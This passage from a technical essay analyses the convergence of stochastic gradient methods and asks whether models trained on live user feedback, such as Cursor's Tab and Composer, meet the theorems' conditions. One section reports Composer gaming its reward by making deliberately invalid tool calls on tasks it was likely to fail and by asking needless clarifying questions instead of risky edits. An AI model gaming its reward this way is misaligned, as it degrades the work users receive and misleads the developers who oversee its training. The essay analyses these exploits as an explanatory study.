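*On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020), by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, also used higher moments to allow larger steps, and derived boundedness from assumptions about the loss. Lauand and Meyn's survey credits an earlier paper with almost-sure convergence over the full range of ρ for averaged estimates in linear problems. Lauand and Meyn go further by handling Markovian noise without assuming boundedness and by giving error rates, but they assume that the noise has finite moments of every order and that the mean field leads to the same target from every starting point.

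For non-convex losses, Jin and colleagues replaced the square-sum condition with the condition that the p-th powers of the step sizes have a finite sum for some p above 2. They prove that the loss converges almost surely to its value at some stationary point. If the noise also has bounded moments of order 2p − 2 near the stationary points, the gradient tends to zero. Their proof counts how often the loss can rise through a given range of values. Any such range contains a narrower band with no stationary points. In that band the gradient stays above a fixed level and pushes the loss back down, so the expected number of rises is finite. To find the band, they assume that the loss can be differentiated as many times as it has parameters. Networks of rectified linear units, which are common, don't satisfy this assumption because each unit has a kink at zero.

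### The noise floor of a constant step size

Theorems for slowly shrinking steps still do not cover a step size that never shrinks. Consider again the estimate x of a mean, updated by x ← x + a(y − x) from independent measurements y with variance s². By the earlier formula for one correction, its expected squared distance v from the mean stops changing when

v = (1 − a)²v + a²s², which gives v = as²/(2 − a).

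This variance is the noise floor. With a = 0.1 and s = 3 it is about 0.47, the same as for a plain average of 19 measurements, so the typical error is about 0.69 however long the run continues. At this step size, a starting error shrinks tenfold in 22 corrections. Halving the step size roughly halves the noise floor, but the same tenfold reduction then takes 45 corrections. For a strongly convex loss with curvature at least m, Weissmann's one-step bound implies a floor of at most as²/m if the step size is small enough.

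A constant step size can also shift the average estimate. Consider the single pair of answers for which 70% of annotators prefer A, with the score difference d as the only parameter. The update is d ← d + a(y − σ(d)). Once the distribution of d has settled, the average correction is zero, so the average predicted probability is exactly 0.7. But σ is curved, so the average of d differs slightly from the root. With a = 0.1, the average is about 0.01 too high, while d typically fluctuates by about 0.22. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, find the same orders of magnitude, √a for the fluctuations and a for the bias, in a general setting with a smooth mean field. They note that without smoothness the bias is generally of order √a.

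This bias vanishes if the mean field is linear and the data are independent. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (Huo, Chen and Xie, 2022) shows that correlated data produce a bias even in the linear case, again in proportion to a.

For example, suppose two equally common groups of users give feedback on one parameter θ. Feedback from group A produces the correction 1 − θ, and feedback from group B produces 3(0 − θ). The mean field is 0.5 − 2θ, so the target is 0.25. If the groups arrive in random order, the average estimate settles at exactly 0.25. If instead the next user comes from the other group with probability 0.1, each group arrives in runs of ten on average, and the bias with step size a is 1.5a/(1 + 6a). The average estimate is then 0.344 with a = 0.1 and 0.264 with a = 0.01.

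The bias arises because the estimate moves towards 0 during a run of group B. Group B's corrections are proportional to the estimate's distance from 0, so they shrink during the run, and group B has less influence than it has in the mean field. Shuffling stored feedback before training would remove the effect.

In this example, the order in which the data arrive does not depend on θ. Allmeier and Gast also allow the current parameters to influence which data come next, and the bias is still of order a. Their target is then a point where the average correction is zero under the data those parameters produce.

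### What averaging repairs

Polyak–Ruppert averaging, a technique from around 1990, reports the average of the estimates along a run instead of the last one. For the estimate of a mean, adding up all N corrections shows why it works. Their sum is a times the sum of all the differences y − x, and it must also equal the total change in x. Therefore

average of x = average of y − (total change in x)/(aN).

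The average of the estimates equals the ordinary average of the measurements, apart from a term that shrinks like 1/N. If x ends 10 away from where it started after 10,000 corrections with a = 0.1, that term is 0.01. Averaging therefore removes the noise floor, although the individual estimates keep fluctuating.

Averaging does not remove the bias. In the two-group example, the average over an endless run with a = 0.01 is 0.264, not 0.25. Huo and colleagues reduce the bias by running the procedure at two step sizes, a and 2a, and subtracting the second average from twice the first. Since the bias is nearly proportional to a, most of it cancels. With step sizes 0.01 and 0.02, the averages are 0.2642 and 0.2768, and the combination is 0.2515. Both runs can use the same data stream.

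The bias also limits how slowly the step sizes should shrink. Lauand and Meyn show that, after averaging, the expected squared error is at most a constant times the larger of aₙ² and 1/n. If aₙ = n^(−1/4), then after a million corrections aₙ² is 0.001 and 1/n is 0.000001, so a bias of order aₙ could dominate the error. They recommend small exponents only when the noise is a martingale difference or its size does not depend on the parameters. In other problems, including many in reinforcement learning, slowly shrinking steps may leave a large bias.

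Individual estimates can be unbounded even when their average converges, as Mahajan, Niculescu and Vidyasagar (2026) note in *Vector generalizations of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem and stochastic gradient descent with delays*. For example, the terms of the sequence −1, +√2, −√3, +√4, … grow without limit in magnitude, but their average tends to zero. A developer who relies on averaging therefore has to deploy the averaged parameters rather than the latest ones. Mahajan and colleagues use a vector version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem to prove that the estimates themselves converge when gradients arrive late.

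### Convergence to a bounded set

Shrinking the step size removes the noise floor, but not the effect of a disturbance that is itself proportional to the step size. Liu and colleagues, whose extension of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem confines Vₙ to a bounded interval in this case, also give the size of the interval. For the inequality

E[Vₙ₊₁ | past] ≤ (1 − c₁aₙ)Vₙ + c₂aₙ,

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, it runs from 0 to c₂/c₁. As before, the step sizes must meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and no single change in Vₙ may exceed a constant times aₙ(Vₙ + 1).

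The proof applies the original theorem to the square of Vₙ's excess over c₂/c₁. When Vₙ is above that level, the pull outweighs the disturbance on average. The remaining term is the square of the change in Vₙ, which is proportional to aₙ² and therefore has a finite sum. The theorem also implies that, with step sizes n^(−3/4), the excess shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/4).

This limits the error from a constant bias b in the corrections. The bias adds the term 2aₙ(θₙ − θ∗)·b to the inequality for the squared distance, and this term is at most aₙ(mVₙ + ‖b‖²/m). The first part cancels half of the progress term, 2maₙVₙ, which leaves c₁ = m and c₂ = ‖b‖²/m, apart from terms of order aₙ². If the corrections grow at most in proportion to the distance, the estimate therefore ends up within ‖b‖/m of the target. When estimating a mean, m is 1, so if every measurement is 0.5 too high, the bound is 0.5,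 which is also the actual error. In a direction with curvature 0.1, the same bias could move the estimate by 5.

Liu and colleagues developed the theorem for reinforcement learning algorithms that may never settle at one point, such as linear SARSA, which can keep moving within a bounded region whatever the learning rate. The theorem does not cover constant step sizes, whose squares have an infinite sum.

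### How long convergence can take

Almost-sure convergence does not guarantee a small error after any given number of corrections. Suppose the mean field is a straight line with slope 0.1, the step size is 1/n, and there is no noise. The nth correction multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1/n, so the error after N corrections is roughly proportional to N^(−0.1). Reducing the initial error tenfold takes about 5 billion corrections. After 500 corrections, roughly the number used to train InstructGPT's reward model, about half of it would remain.

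The table compares this schedule with three others at the same slope. The last column gives the variance caused by noise after a million corrections, as a multiple of s², the variance of a single correction.

| Step size | Corrections needed to cut the initial error tenfold, without noise | Variance after a million corrections, divided by s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | about 5 billion | 0.13 |
| 1/n^0.75 | about 1,900 | 0.0002 |
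| 1/√n | about 150 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 (constant) | about 230 | 0.50 |

With the schedule 1/n, the effects of the starting point and of early noise fade at the same very slow rate. A developer who knew the slope could use 10/n, which would reduce the variance to 0.0001 times s², in line with Lai and Yuan's formula for a known slope. But a neural network has many directions with different curvatures, so no single multiple of 1/n suits them all. The schedule 1/√n fails the second Robbins–Monro condition, yet after a million corrections it is far more accurate than 1/n, which meets both.

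### Why rare shocks slow down a single run

Even with well-chosen steps, the guarantee for a single run is weaker than for an average over many runs. Ou and colleagues studied the gap between the current loss and its minimum for convex losses. At a fixed correction k, the expected gap can be as small as about k^(−1/2). But they constructed smooth problems in which the gap along almost every run shrinks no faster than about k^(−1/3). If the parameters must stay within limits and the best allowed point lies on the boundary, where the gradient is not zero, the best possible rate falls to about k^(−1/4). They also gave step sizes that achieve both single-run rates, up to logarithmic factors.

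The shocks of size √n from earlier in this section account for the difference. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 1, and training has reached about correction k = 1,000,000, where the step size is 1/√k = 0.001. At each correction, there is about a one-in-a-million chance of a shock of size 1,000. Such a shock moves the estimate by 1, and the estimate then takes about 1,000 corrections to recover. The chance that the estimate is recovering from a shock at any given time is therefore about 0.001, so shocks add only about 0.001 to the expected loss. But the chance of at least one shock between corrections k and 2k is about 50%, and it is the same for every later doubling. A run that continues forever therefore keeps returning to a loss far above 0.001.

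Smaller steps soften the shocks but slow down progress where the loss is nearly flat. With step size a, closing the gap to r in such a region can take a total movement ka of about 1/r, so the remaining gap is about 1/(ka). The exponents come from balancing this against the damage from noise:

- For the expected gap, the noise contributes about a. Setting a = 1/(ka) gives a = k^(−1/2) and a gap of k^(−1/2).
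- In a single run, the largest shock moves the parameter by about a√k, which costs a²k if the loss is quadratic. Setting a²k = 1/(ka) gives a = k^(−2/3) and a gap of k^(−1/3).
- At a boundary with a nonzero gradient, the same shock costs about a√k. Setting a√k = 1/(ka) gives a = k^(−3/4) and a gap of k^(−1/4).

If the constants are all 1, the expected gap falls to 0.001 after about a million corrections, but a single run can be expected to stay below 0.001 only after a billion or a trillion. Adapting the step size does not help in the worst case, because the developer has to choose it before seeing the shock. Averaging does help, because if a shock affects the next 1,000 corrections, they make up only a thousandth of a run of a million. The gap for suitable averages shrinks almost as fast as k^(−1/2), even along a single run.

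These lower bounds depend on shocks that can become arbitrarily large while the variance stays finite. A linear reward model with bounded features cannot have such shocks. Ou and colleagues note that when large shocks are sufficiently improbable, bounds that hold with high probability at each time imply almost-sure rates that are worse only by logarithmic factors. The gradients of a fully trained network have no obvious upper limit, so a developer would need evidence about their largest values as well as their variance.

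A developer who has to release a model on a given date needs a guarantee for a finite number of corrections, and a constant step size can provide one. For a strongly convex loss, the expected squared distance after N corrections is at most (1 − ma)ᴺ times the initial squared distance, plus as²/m. With m = 0.1, a = 0.001, s = 1 and an initial distance of 10, this is at most 0.02 after about 92,000 corrections. By Markov's inequality, the squared distance then exceeds 0.4 with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee covers only one release, and to keep the total risk at 5% over 20 releases by the same method, the developer would have to raise the limit from 0.4 to 8.

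## Do models updated from user feedback meet the conditions?

Models updated from user feedback probably don't meet the conditions, although the step sizes in the best-documented live systems are undisclosed. Any training schedule that restarts in every round fails the second Robbins–Monro condition, and published accounts of live systems also describe departures from the theorem's other assumptions.

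Live updating is unusual. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the typical language model as a static product that does not improve from the tasks it performs after release. Anthropic in 2022, and Meta in 2023 for Llama 2, collected comparisons every week and retrained their reward models as the data came in, but the comparisons came from annotators rather than users. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) defines this kind of loop as training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the newest round's share of the data shrinks like the step size of a running average. Newer systems that learn from users tend to favour recent data, which removes this decay.

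### Cursor Tab

The most detailed accounts of live training come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product took the name Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The training accounts use the older name.

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company wanted Tab to make a suggestion only when the user was likely enough to accept it. One option was to train a second model to predict acceptance and filter out weak suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had such a filter in 2022, with 11 input features and a threshold of 15%. Cursor instead chose to train the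 Tab model to avoid making weak suggestions.

In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

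Tab learns from these rewards by a policy gradient method, which makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. If π(action) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, the simplest form of the update is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ × reward × ∇ log π(action).

This is a Robbins–Monro procedure whose mean field is the gradient of the average reward. Suppose Tab shows a suggestion with probability q = σ(θ), where θ is a single parameter, and users accept it 40% of the time. At q = 0.5, an acceptance raises θ by 0.375aₙ, a rejection lowers it by 0.125aₙ, and withholding the suggestion leaves it unchanged. The average change in θ is 0.0375aₙ, so Tab shows the suggestion more often over time.

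In general, the mean field in this example is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). Unless p is exactly 25%, it has no finite root, so θ has no value to converge to. The mean field keeps pushing θ up if p is higher and down if p is lower, though more and more weakly. The behaviour can still settle, because q approaches 1 or 0. The same thing happened to the reward model's score difference when annotators were unanimous.

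The update follows the true gradient only if the data are on-policy, meaning that they come from the policy being updated. Suppose Tab has moved to q = 0.2, but the developer still uses data collected when q was 0.5. The average correction still has the right sign, but it is 0.06aₙ instead of 0.024aₙ. In a network where many kinds of suggestion share parameters, the errors would differ between kinds and could move the root.

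Cursor therefore releases a new version soon after each training step. Rolling out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per step. At this pace, counting releases is nearly the same as counting gradient steps.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, and most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

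### Composer and its reward exploits

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on its own evaluations and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A round takes about five hours, which allows up to about 1,750 rounds a year.

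Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error and does not say how many rounds of training produced the results. The results are evidence that the model improved over some period, but a training procedure can improve a model without converging.

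Neither of these accounts describes a separate reward model. The rewards come directly from users' behaviour, and each correction changes the policy, which is a full neural network. The convergence result for a linear reward model with fixed features does not apply, because Cursor has no such model to train.

Live training also led Composer to exploit its rewards in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

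In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually have reversed the incentive, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

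Both exploits use the same arithmetic that Cursor used deliberately for Tab. In the simplest policy gradient update, an example with a reward of zero has no effect, so discarding an example is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero. An action that always earns zero is therefore better than any action with a negative expected reward. Suppose a successful task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. If the chance of success is 30%, attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.4, so a broken call earns more. A reward of zero for silence was sensible for Tab, because silence is the right response when users will probably reject a suggestion, but Composer's broken calls received the equivalent of zero by accident, because those examples were discarded.

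Smaller steps would only have delayed these exploits, because the corrections followed the mean field, which led towards broken tool calls and needless questions. Each repair changed the reward, and therefore the mean field and the target, so a convergence argument would have to start again from that point.

Jackson and colleagues treat each exploit as a bug report. They argue that exploits are more likely in live training than in simulation but harder to sustain, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. The clarifying questions count against this argument, because the reward didn't reveal the problem and Cursor had to find it by monitoring the editing rate.

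### Other systems that learn from use

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Echo* how Tencent trained a code-completion model on what programmers write after seeing a suggestion. They tested the method in CodeBuddy, a product with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each make 273 requests a day on average. For each request, the system waits until the programmer has moved on, then records the code that is now where the suggestion appeared. A second language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, a verifier removes doubtful examples, and the completion model learns to produce what remains.

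Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company. The main training set was a fixed collection of 50,000 examples. These large gains came as the team revised how it extracted, filtered and mixed the data, so the five-month curve does not show the same procedure approaching one target.

Those choices also determine the target. In real use, the right completion is often empty, but Dong and colleagues found that too many empty examples made the model too reluctant to make suggestions. With 50,000 examples, a ratio of one empty to ten non-empty worked best. The root of the mean field is then the best fit to this curated mixture rather than to users' raw behaviour.

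*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that were updated daily for up to a year, with simulated users. The models attempted 30 tasks a day, such as buying a product in a simulated web shop. Each night, a training program updated an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the attempts a judge had accepted, and replayed the most recent lessons from earlier days. When the model judged its own attempts, its performance rose and then declined.

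Learning from users' reactions also went wrong in some conditions. One version of a separate judge misclassified polite thanks after a failed purchase as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on such examples on the first night. In another test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end with worse results (rank correlation −0.81).

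When users politely thank a system that has failed, they add bias to the feedback rather than the zero-mean noise the theorem assumes. Collecting more of these reactions would give a more precise estimate of the average, but the average would still be wrong. The main comparisons varied the judge but kept the training budget the same, so they do not show whether a shrinking learning rate would have prevented the decline.

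Other research systems update in the background while an agent continues to work. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extracts training signals from users' replies, corrections and repeated questions. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates a reward model at fixed intervals, for example every few hundred steps of policy training. At each update, an expert model rather than a user grades fresh answers from the latest policy, and the reward model learns from the grades.

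### What developers disclose about the step size

Cursor's accounts of live training for Tab and Composer give neither a learning rate nor a schedule. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is more detailed but covers reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, not the live loop. It names the optimiser, Adam, but not the learning rate or schedule. The report does mention that the updates are small, with the changes from one training step compressing to a few gigabytes in a model of about a trillion parameters. However, small updates do not show that the step size shrinks over time, which the Robbins–Monro conditions require.

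Adam itself departs from the theorem because its effective step size depends on the current observation. It divides each parameter's correction by the root mean square of recent gradients, including the current one. The effect can be small. In the earlier example, the correction at the target is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. If Adam runs without momentum and gives the current gradient a weight of 0.001 in the average of squares, which is a common setting, the average step at the target, which should be zero, is about −0.001 times the learning rate. A typical step is about as large as the learning rate. This bias is far smaller than the one that clipping caused in the same example.

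The evaluation before each Composer release similarly affects how the theory applies. If Cursor discards a version that fails, that round's step size becomes zero after the company has seen the result.

Kongsilp publishes a learning rate of 0.0001 and a maximum of 40 steps a night. If the rate stays constant through the night, a full night adds 0.004 to the sum of the step sizes and 0.0000004 to the sum of their squares. After a year of full nights, the totals are 1.46 and 0.000146. The sum of squares is tiny, but it would grow without bound if the nights continued forever.

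### Why a repeated schedule fails

The same calculation applies to a schedule that decays within each round. Let the step sizes in one round be b₁, b₂, …, b_N, and suppose every round repeats them. Write S for their sum and Q for the sum of their squares. After R rounds, the totals are

- R × S for the step sizes, and
- R × Q for their squares.

Both sums grow without limit as R grows, so the first Robbins–Monro condition holds and the second fails, however steeply the learning rate falls within a round. The more permissive theorems for slowly shrinking steps do not apply either, because they still require the step size to tend to zero, and here it returns to b₁ at the start of every round.

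Estimating a mean shows how restarting the step sizes loses information. Suppose each round uses 100 fresh measurements with variance s² and the step sizes 1, 1/2, …, 1/100. The first step has size 1, so it erases everything from earlier rounds. By the end of the round, the estimate is the average of that round's 100 measurements, with a variance of s²/100. After a thousand rounds, the variance is still s²/100, whereas a running average that never restarted would have a variance of s²/100,000.

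The first step of a real training run is rarely large enough to completely erase the effect of earlier training, but repeating the schedule still leaves a noise floor. Developers can limit the noise in the versions users receive by releasing each one at the end of a round, when the steps are smallest. Restarting the schedule also affects what a neural network retains from earlier training, which is a separate problem from the sum of squared step sizes.

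To meet both conditions, the developer would have to shrink the whole schedule from round to round. If round k uses the step sizes c_k b₁, …, c_k b_N, then the totals over all rounds are

S × (c₁ + c₂ + …) and Q × (c₁² + c₂² + …).

The multipliers c_k must therefore satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions themselves. The choice c_k = 1/k satisfies both conditions and makes the peak learning rate in the tenth round a tenth of the first peak. In the example of the mean, the variance would then be about 0.002s² after 100 rounds and 0.0002s² after 1,000, and would keep falling.

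This schedule would soon make frequent updates almost useless for learning anything new. With a round every five hours, the 1,752 rounds in the first year would have about the same total step size as eight rounds at the original rate. The second year would add the equivalent of only about 0.7 of a round. A company that wants its model to respond to new programming languages or new users has a good reason not to use this schedule.

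Larger batches could replace smaller steps. Averaging a correction over B independent examples divides the variance of its noise by B. With a small constant step size, the noise terms have a finite sum if the batch size grows slightly faster than the round number k, for instance as k^1.1. But after a year of five-hour rounds, the batch would have to be about 3,700 times its original size. Cursor already uses billions of tokens per round, so it would need trillions every five hours. Larger batches also would not reduce biases such as the one from discarded tool calls.

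Any one sequence of corrections also lasts only a limited time. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open-source base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. A new model of a different size has a different set of parameters, so its training cannot continue the old sequence θₙ. For a model in service for a few months, the relevant guarantee covers a finite number of corrections.

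### The assumptions and the practice

The table compares each assumption of the convergence proof with the published accounts. The assumption in the last row is implicit in the proof, which follows a single sequence of estimates.

| Assumption | What happens in practice | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The step sizes have an infinite sum. | A constant learning rate, or a schedule that repeats, adds the same amount in every round. Cursor's live learning rates are undisclosed. | Yes, if the rate or schedule repeats forever. Unknown for Cursor. |
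| The squared step sizes have a finite sum. | Repeated rates and schedules also add the same sum of squares in every round. | No, unless the peak rate shrinks fast enough from round to round. Unknown for Cursor. |
| The target stays fixed. | Cursor changed Composer's rewards after the exploits, and Tencent's team revised its data over five months. | No. |
| The noise has mean zero given the past. | Fresh data from the current version help. Old data, selective discarding and polite thanks for failures introduce a bias. | At best approximately. |
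| The mean field points towards the target. | The loss of a full neural network is not convex. Even the one-parameter version of Tab usually has no finite target. | No general guarantee. |
| The corrections do not grow too fast. | Tab's simplified rewards are bounded, but the gradients of a full network have no obvious upper limit. | Unknown. |
| The step size does not depend on the current observation. | Adam uses the current gradient to scale the step, and a failed evaluation can cancel an update to Composer. | No, though Adam's effect can be small. |
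| The same parameters remain in use. | Developers replace base models and change their size. | Only until the next replacement. |

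## What happens when users' preferences drift?

If the target keeps moving, steps that shrink to zero eventually become too small to follow it. A constant step size can keep up, but it leaves a permanent error that depends on the noise and the speed of the target. Drift is movement caused by something outside the learning system, such as programmers taking up a new language, different people starting to use the product, or the same people coming to expect more from it.

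### Why shrinking steps fall behind

Suppose a running average, with aₙ = 1/n, has processed 10,000 measurements when the mean suddenly changes. After m more measurements, the old ones still make up 10,000/(10,000 + m) of the average, so the gap between the estimate and the new mean is still that fraction of the change. The gap shrinks to 10% of the change only after 90,000 new measurements. With a constant step of 0.01, each update closes 1% of the remaining gap, so it shrinks to 10% after about 230 measurements, however long the run has already lasted.

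A schedule of 1/√n only delays the problem. At n = 10,000 its step is also 0.01, so it absorbs the change about as quickly as the constant step does. If the change came after 100 million measurements, the schedule would need about 23,000 more to absorb it.

Steady drift causes even larger errors. If the mean rises by v between measurements, the running average lags by v(n − 1)/2 after n measurements. This is half the distance the target has moved since the start, and it grows without limit. With a constant step a, each correction closes a fraction a of the gap, so the lag levels off at about v/a, where each correction matches the target's movement. With steps that shrink more slowly than 1/n, the lag is roughly v/aₙ, which also grows without limit, so the theorems that allow such steps do not help here.

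### The best constant step

A larger constant step reduces the lag but raises the noise floor, which is about as²/2 for small a. The expected squared error is the sum of the noise floor and the squared lag:

as²/2 + v²/a².

Its derivative, s²/2 − 2v²/a³, is zero at

a = (4v²/s²)^(1/3).

With s = 1 and v = 0.001, the best step is about 0.016. Noise then adds 0.0079 to the squared error and lag adds 0.0040, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.11. If the target moved eight times as fast, the best step would be four times as large and the root-mean-square error would double.

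A step ten times too small raises the error to about 0.63, while one ten times too large raises it to only about 0.29. A developer who suspects steady drift but doesn't know its speed should therefore err towards larger steps.

The answer changes if the target moves in a random direction each time. Let w be the typical size of its movement between measurements. Each movement adds w² to the expected squared error, and each correction removes a share of about 2a and adds a²s² of noise. These effects balance when the squared error is

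w²/(2a) + as²/2,

which is smallest at a = w/s. With s = 1 and w = 0.001, the best step is 0.001, about a sixteenth of the best step for steady drift, and the error is about 0.03. Random movements mostly cancel, so after 10,000 measurements this target has typically moved about 0.1, while the steady one has moved 10.

The table gives the root-mean-square error after 100 million measurements with s = 1, for targets that move by 0.001 between measurements.

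| Step size | Steady drift | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 50,000 | 5.8 |
| 1/√n | 10 | 0.07 |
| 0.016 (constant) | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 (constant) | 1.0 | 0.03 |

To choose the step size, the developer therefore needs to know both how far users' preferences typically move and whether successive movements tend to go in the same direction.

Restarting the schedule can work well when the target moves, although it wastes information when the target is fixed. In the steady-drift example, a running average that restarts every 126 measurements has an error of about 0.11 at the end of each round, the same as the best constant step. If the developer releases that average and leaves it in use for another 126 measurements, its error rises to about 0.21 as preferences keep drifting. More frequent releases reduce this increase.

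### A guarantee for a moving target

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, extend this calculation to problems with many parameters. They keep the assumptions of the proof for a fixed target: curvature of at least m, a gradient that changes at most K times as fast as the parameters, and zero-mean noise with variance at most s². The target may move at random or in a fixed direction, provided that its average squared movement between corrections is at most Δ². If the run starts at a distance D from the target and uses a constant step a of at most 1/(2K), the expected squared tracking error after n corrections is at most

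(1 − ma)ⁿD² + 2as²/m + 2Δ²/(ma)².

- The first term is the optimisation error, which is what remains of the poor starting point. It shrinks geometrically.
- The second is the noise, which grows with the step size.
- The third is the drift, which grows as the step size falls.

Cutler and colleagues obtain the drift term by separating the error left by the last correction from the target's new movement. If these have lengths p and q, the square of their sum is at most (1 + ma)p² + (1 + 1/(ma))q². The correction has already shrunk p² by enough to offset the factor 1 + ma, so the new movement adds roughly Δ²/(ma) at every correction. Old contributions fade over about 1/(ma) corrections, so they add up to roughly Δ²/(ma)².

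Curvature affects the lag because the mean field is weak where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction with curvature 0.1, the estimate lags a steadily moving target by ten times as much as in a direction with curvature 1.

Ignoring the constant factor of 2, the noise and drift terms are smallest at

a∗ = (2Δ²/(ms²))^(1/3),

unless this exceeds the limit of 1/(2K), in which case the best step is the limit itself. The ratio of drift to noise, Δ/s, decides which case applies.

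- **High drift-to-noise.** If Δ/s is at least √(m/(16K³)), the best step is 1/(2K), about the same as if there were no noise. Old data go out of date before averaging them becomes worthwhile.
- **Low drift-to-noise.** If the ratio is smaller, the best step is a∗, and the squared tracking error is of the order of (Δs²/m²)^(2/3).

For the estimate of a mean, m and K are both 1, so the threshold is 1/4. In the example with s = 1 and v = 0.001, the ratio is 0.001, far below the threshold. Larger batches raise the ratio, because each correction has less noise and the target moves further while the system collects the batch. With B measurements per correction, the ratio is 0.001 × B^1.5, which reaches 1/4 at about B = 40. Cursor's live systems use millions of requests or billions of tokens per round, so they may well be in the high-drift regime, but Cursor doesn't publish the noise or the drift.

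In the low-drift regime, a∗ is a good final step, but starting with it makes early progress slow. Cutler and colleagues therefore propose a schedule that decays to this critical step and no further. The schedule begins at 1/(2K), which quickly removes most of the starting error. Each later stage uses a step halfway between the previous step and a∗, and lasts for about 1.39/(ma) corrections, where a is that stage's step.

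For a mean with s = 1, Δ = 0.001 and a starting distance of 10, the critical step is 0.0126. The schedule has eight stages:

| Stage | Step size | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 33 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 50 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 85 |

After these 283 corrections, the typical error is about 0.11, and the developer can continue at the critical step. In a run that used 0.0126 throughout, the starting error alone would still contribute about 0.28. The advantage is larger for more distant starting points. The steps satisfy the first Robbins–Monro condition and fail the second, which is necessary for the system to keep tracking users' preferences as they drift.

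The schedule depends on a bound for the worst kind of drift with a given Δ, so a∗ can be much too large for a random walk. In the example, it is almost 13 times the best step size and raises the error from 0.03 to 0.08.

Cutler and colleagues also prove a bound for a single run. If very large noise and very large movements are unlikely enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error at any chosen time is, apart from the starting error, at most the sum of the noise and drift terms times a factor proportional to 1 + log(1/δ). To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,750 releases, about a year of Composer's five-hour rounds, a developer would need to make this part of the bound only about 2.9 times as large as for a single release. Markov's inequality would require making it 1,750 times as large. No fixed bound of this kind is enough for an endless run, because the permitted risk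 per release would have to shrink to zero.

Cutler and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data. In one test, they trained a logistic regression with 20 parameters on 200 examples, flipping one randomly chosen label at every step. The formula's step size was close to the best one in practice. The regression penalized large weights, which makes the logistic loss strongly convex, as the theory assumes. A linear reward model with such a penalty also satisfies this assumption, but a full neural network does not.

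Many common optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous movement to each new correction. This can add to the lag, because old gradients keep pushing the estimate in outdated directions. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that for β close to 1 there is a period in which the estimate must lag behind a drifting target, whatever the step size. In the paper's experiments, which included a small neural network, faster drift and stronger momentum both made tracking worse, and plain stochastic gradient descent was comparatively robust. Momentum can still help when the target is fixed, so a setting tuned on a fixed dataset may be a poor choice for continual training.

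### Dynamic regret

Tracking error describes one moment. Dynamic regret adds up the cost of being behind over a whole run:

the sum, over all times t, of fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θₜ∗),

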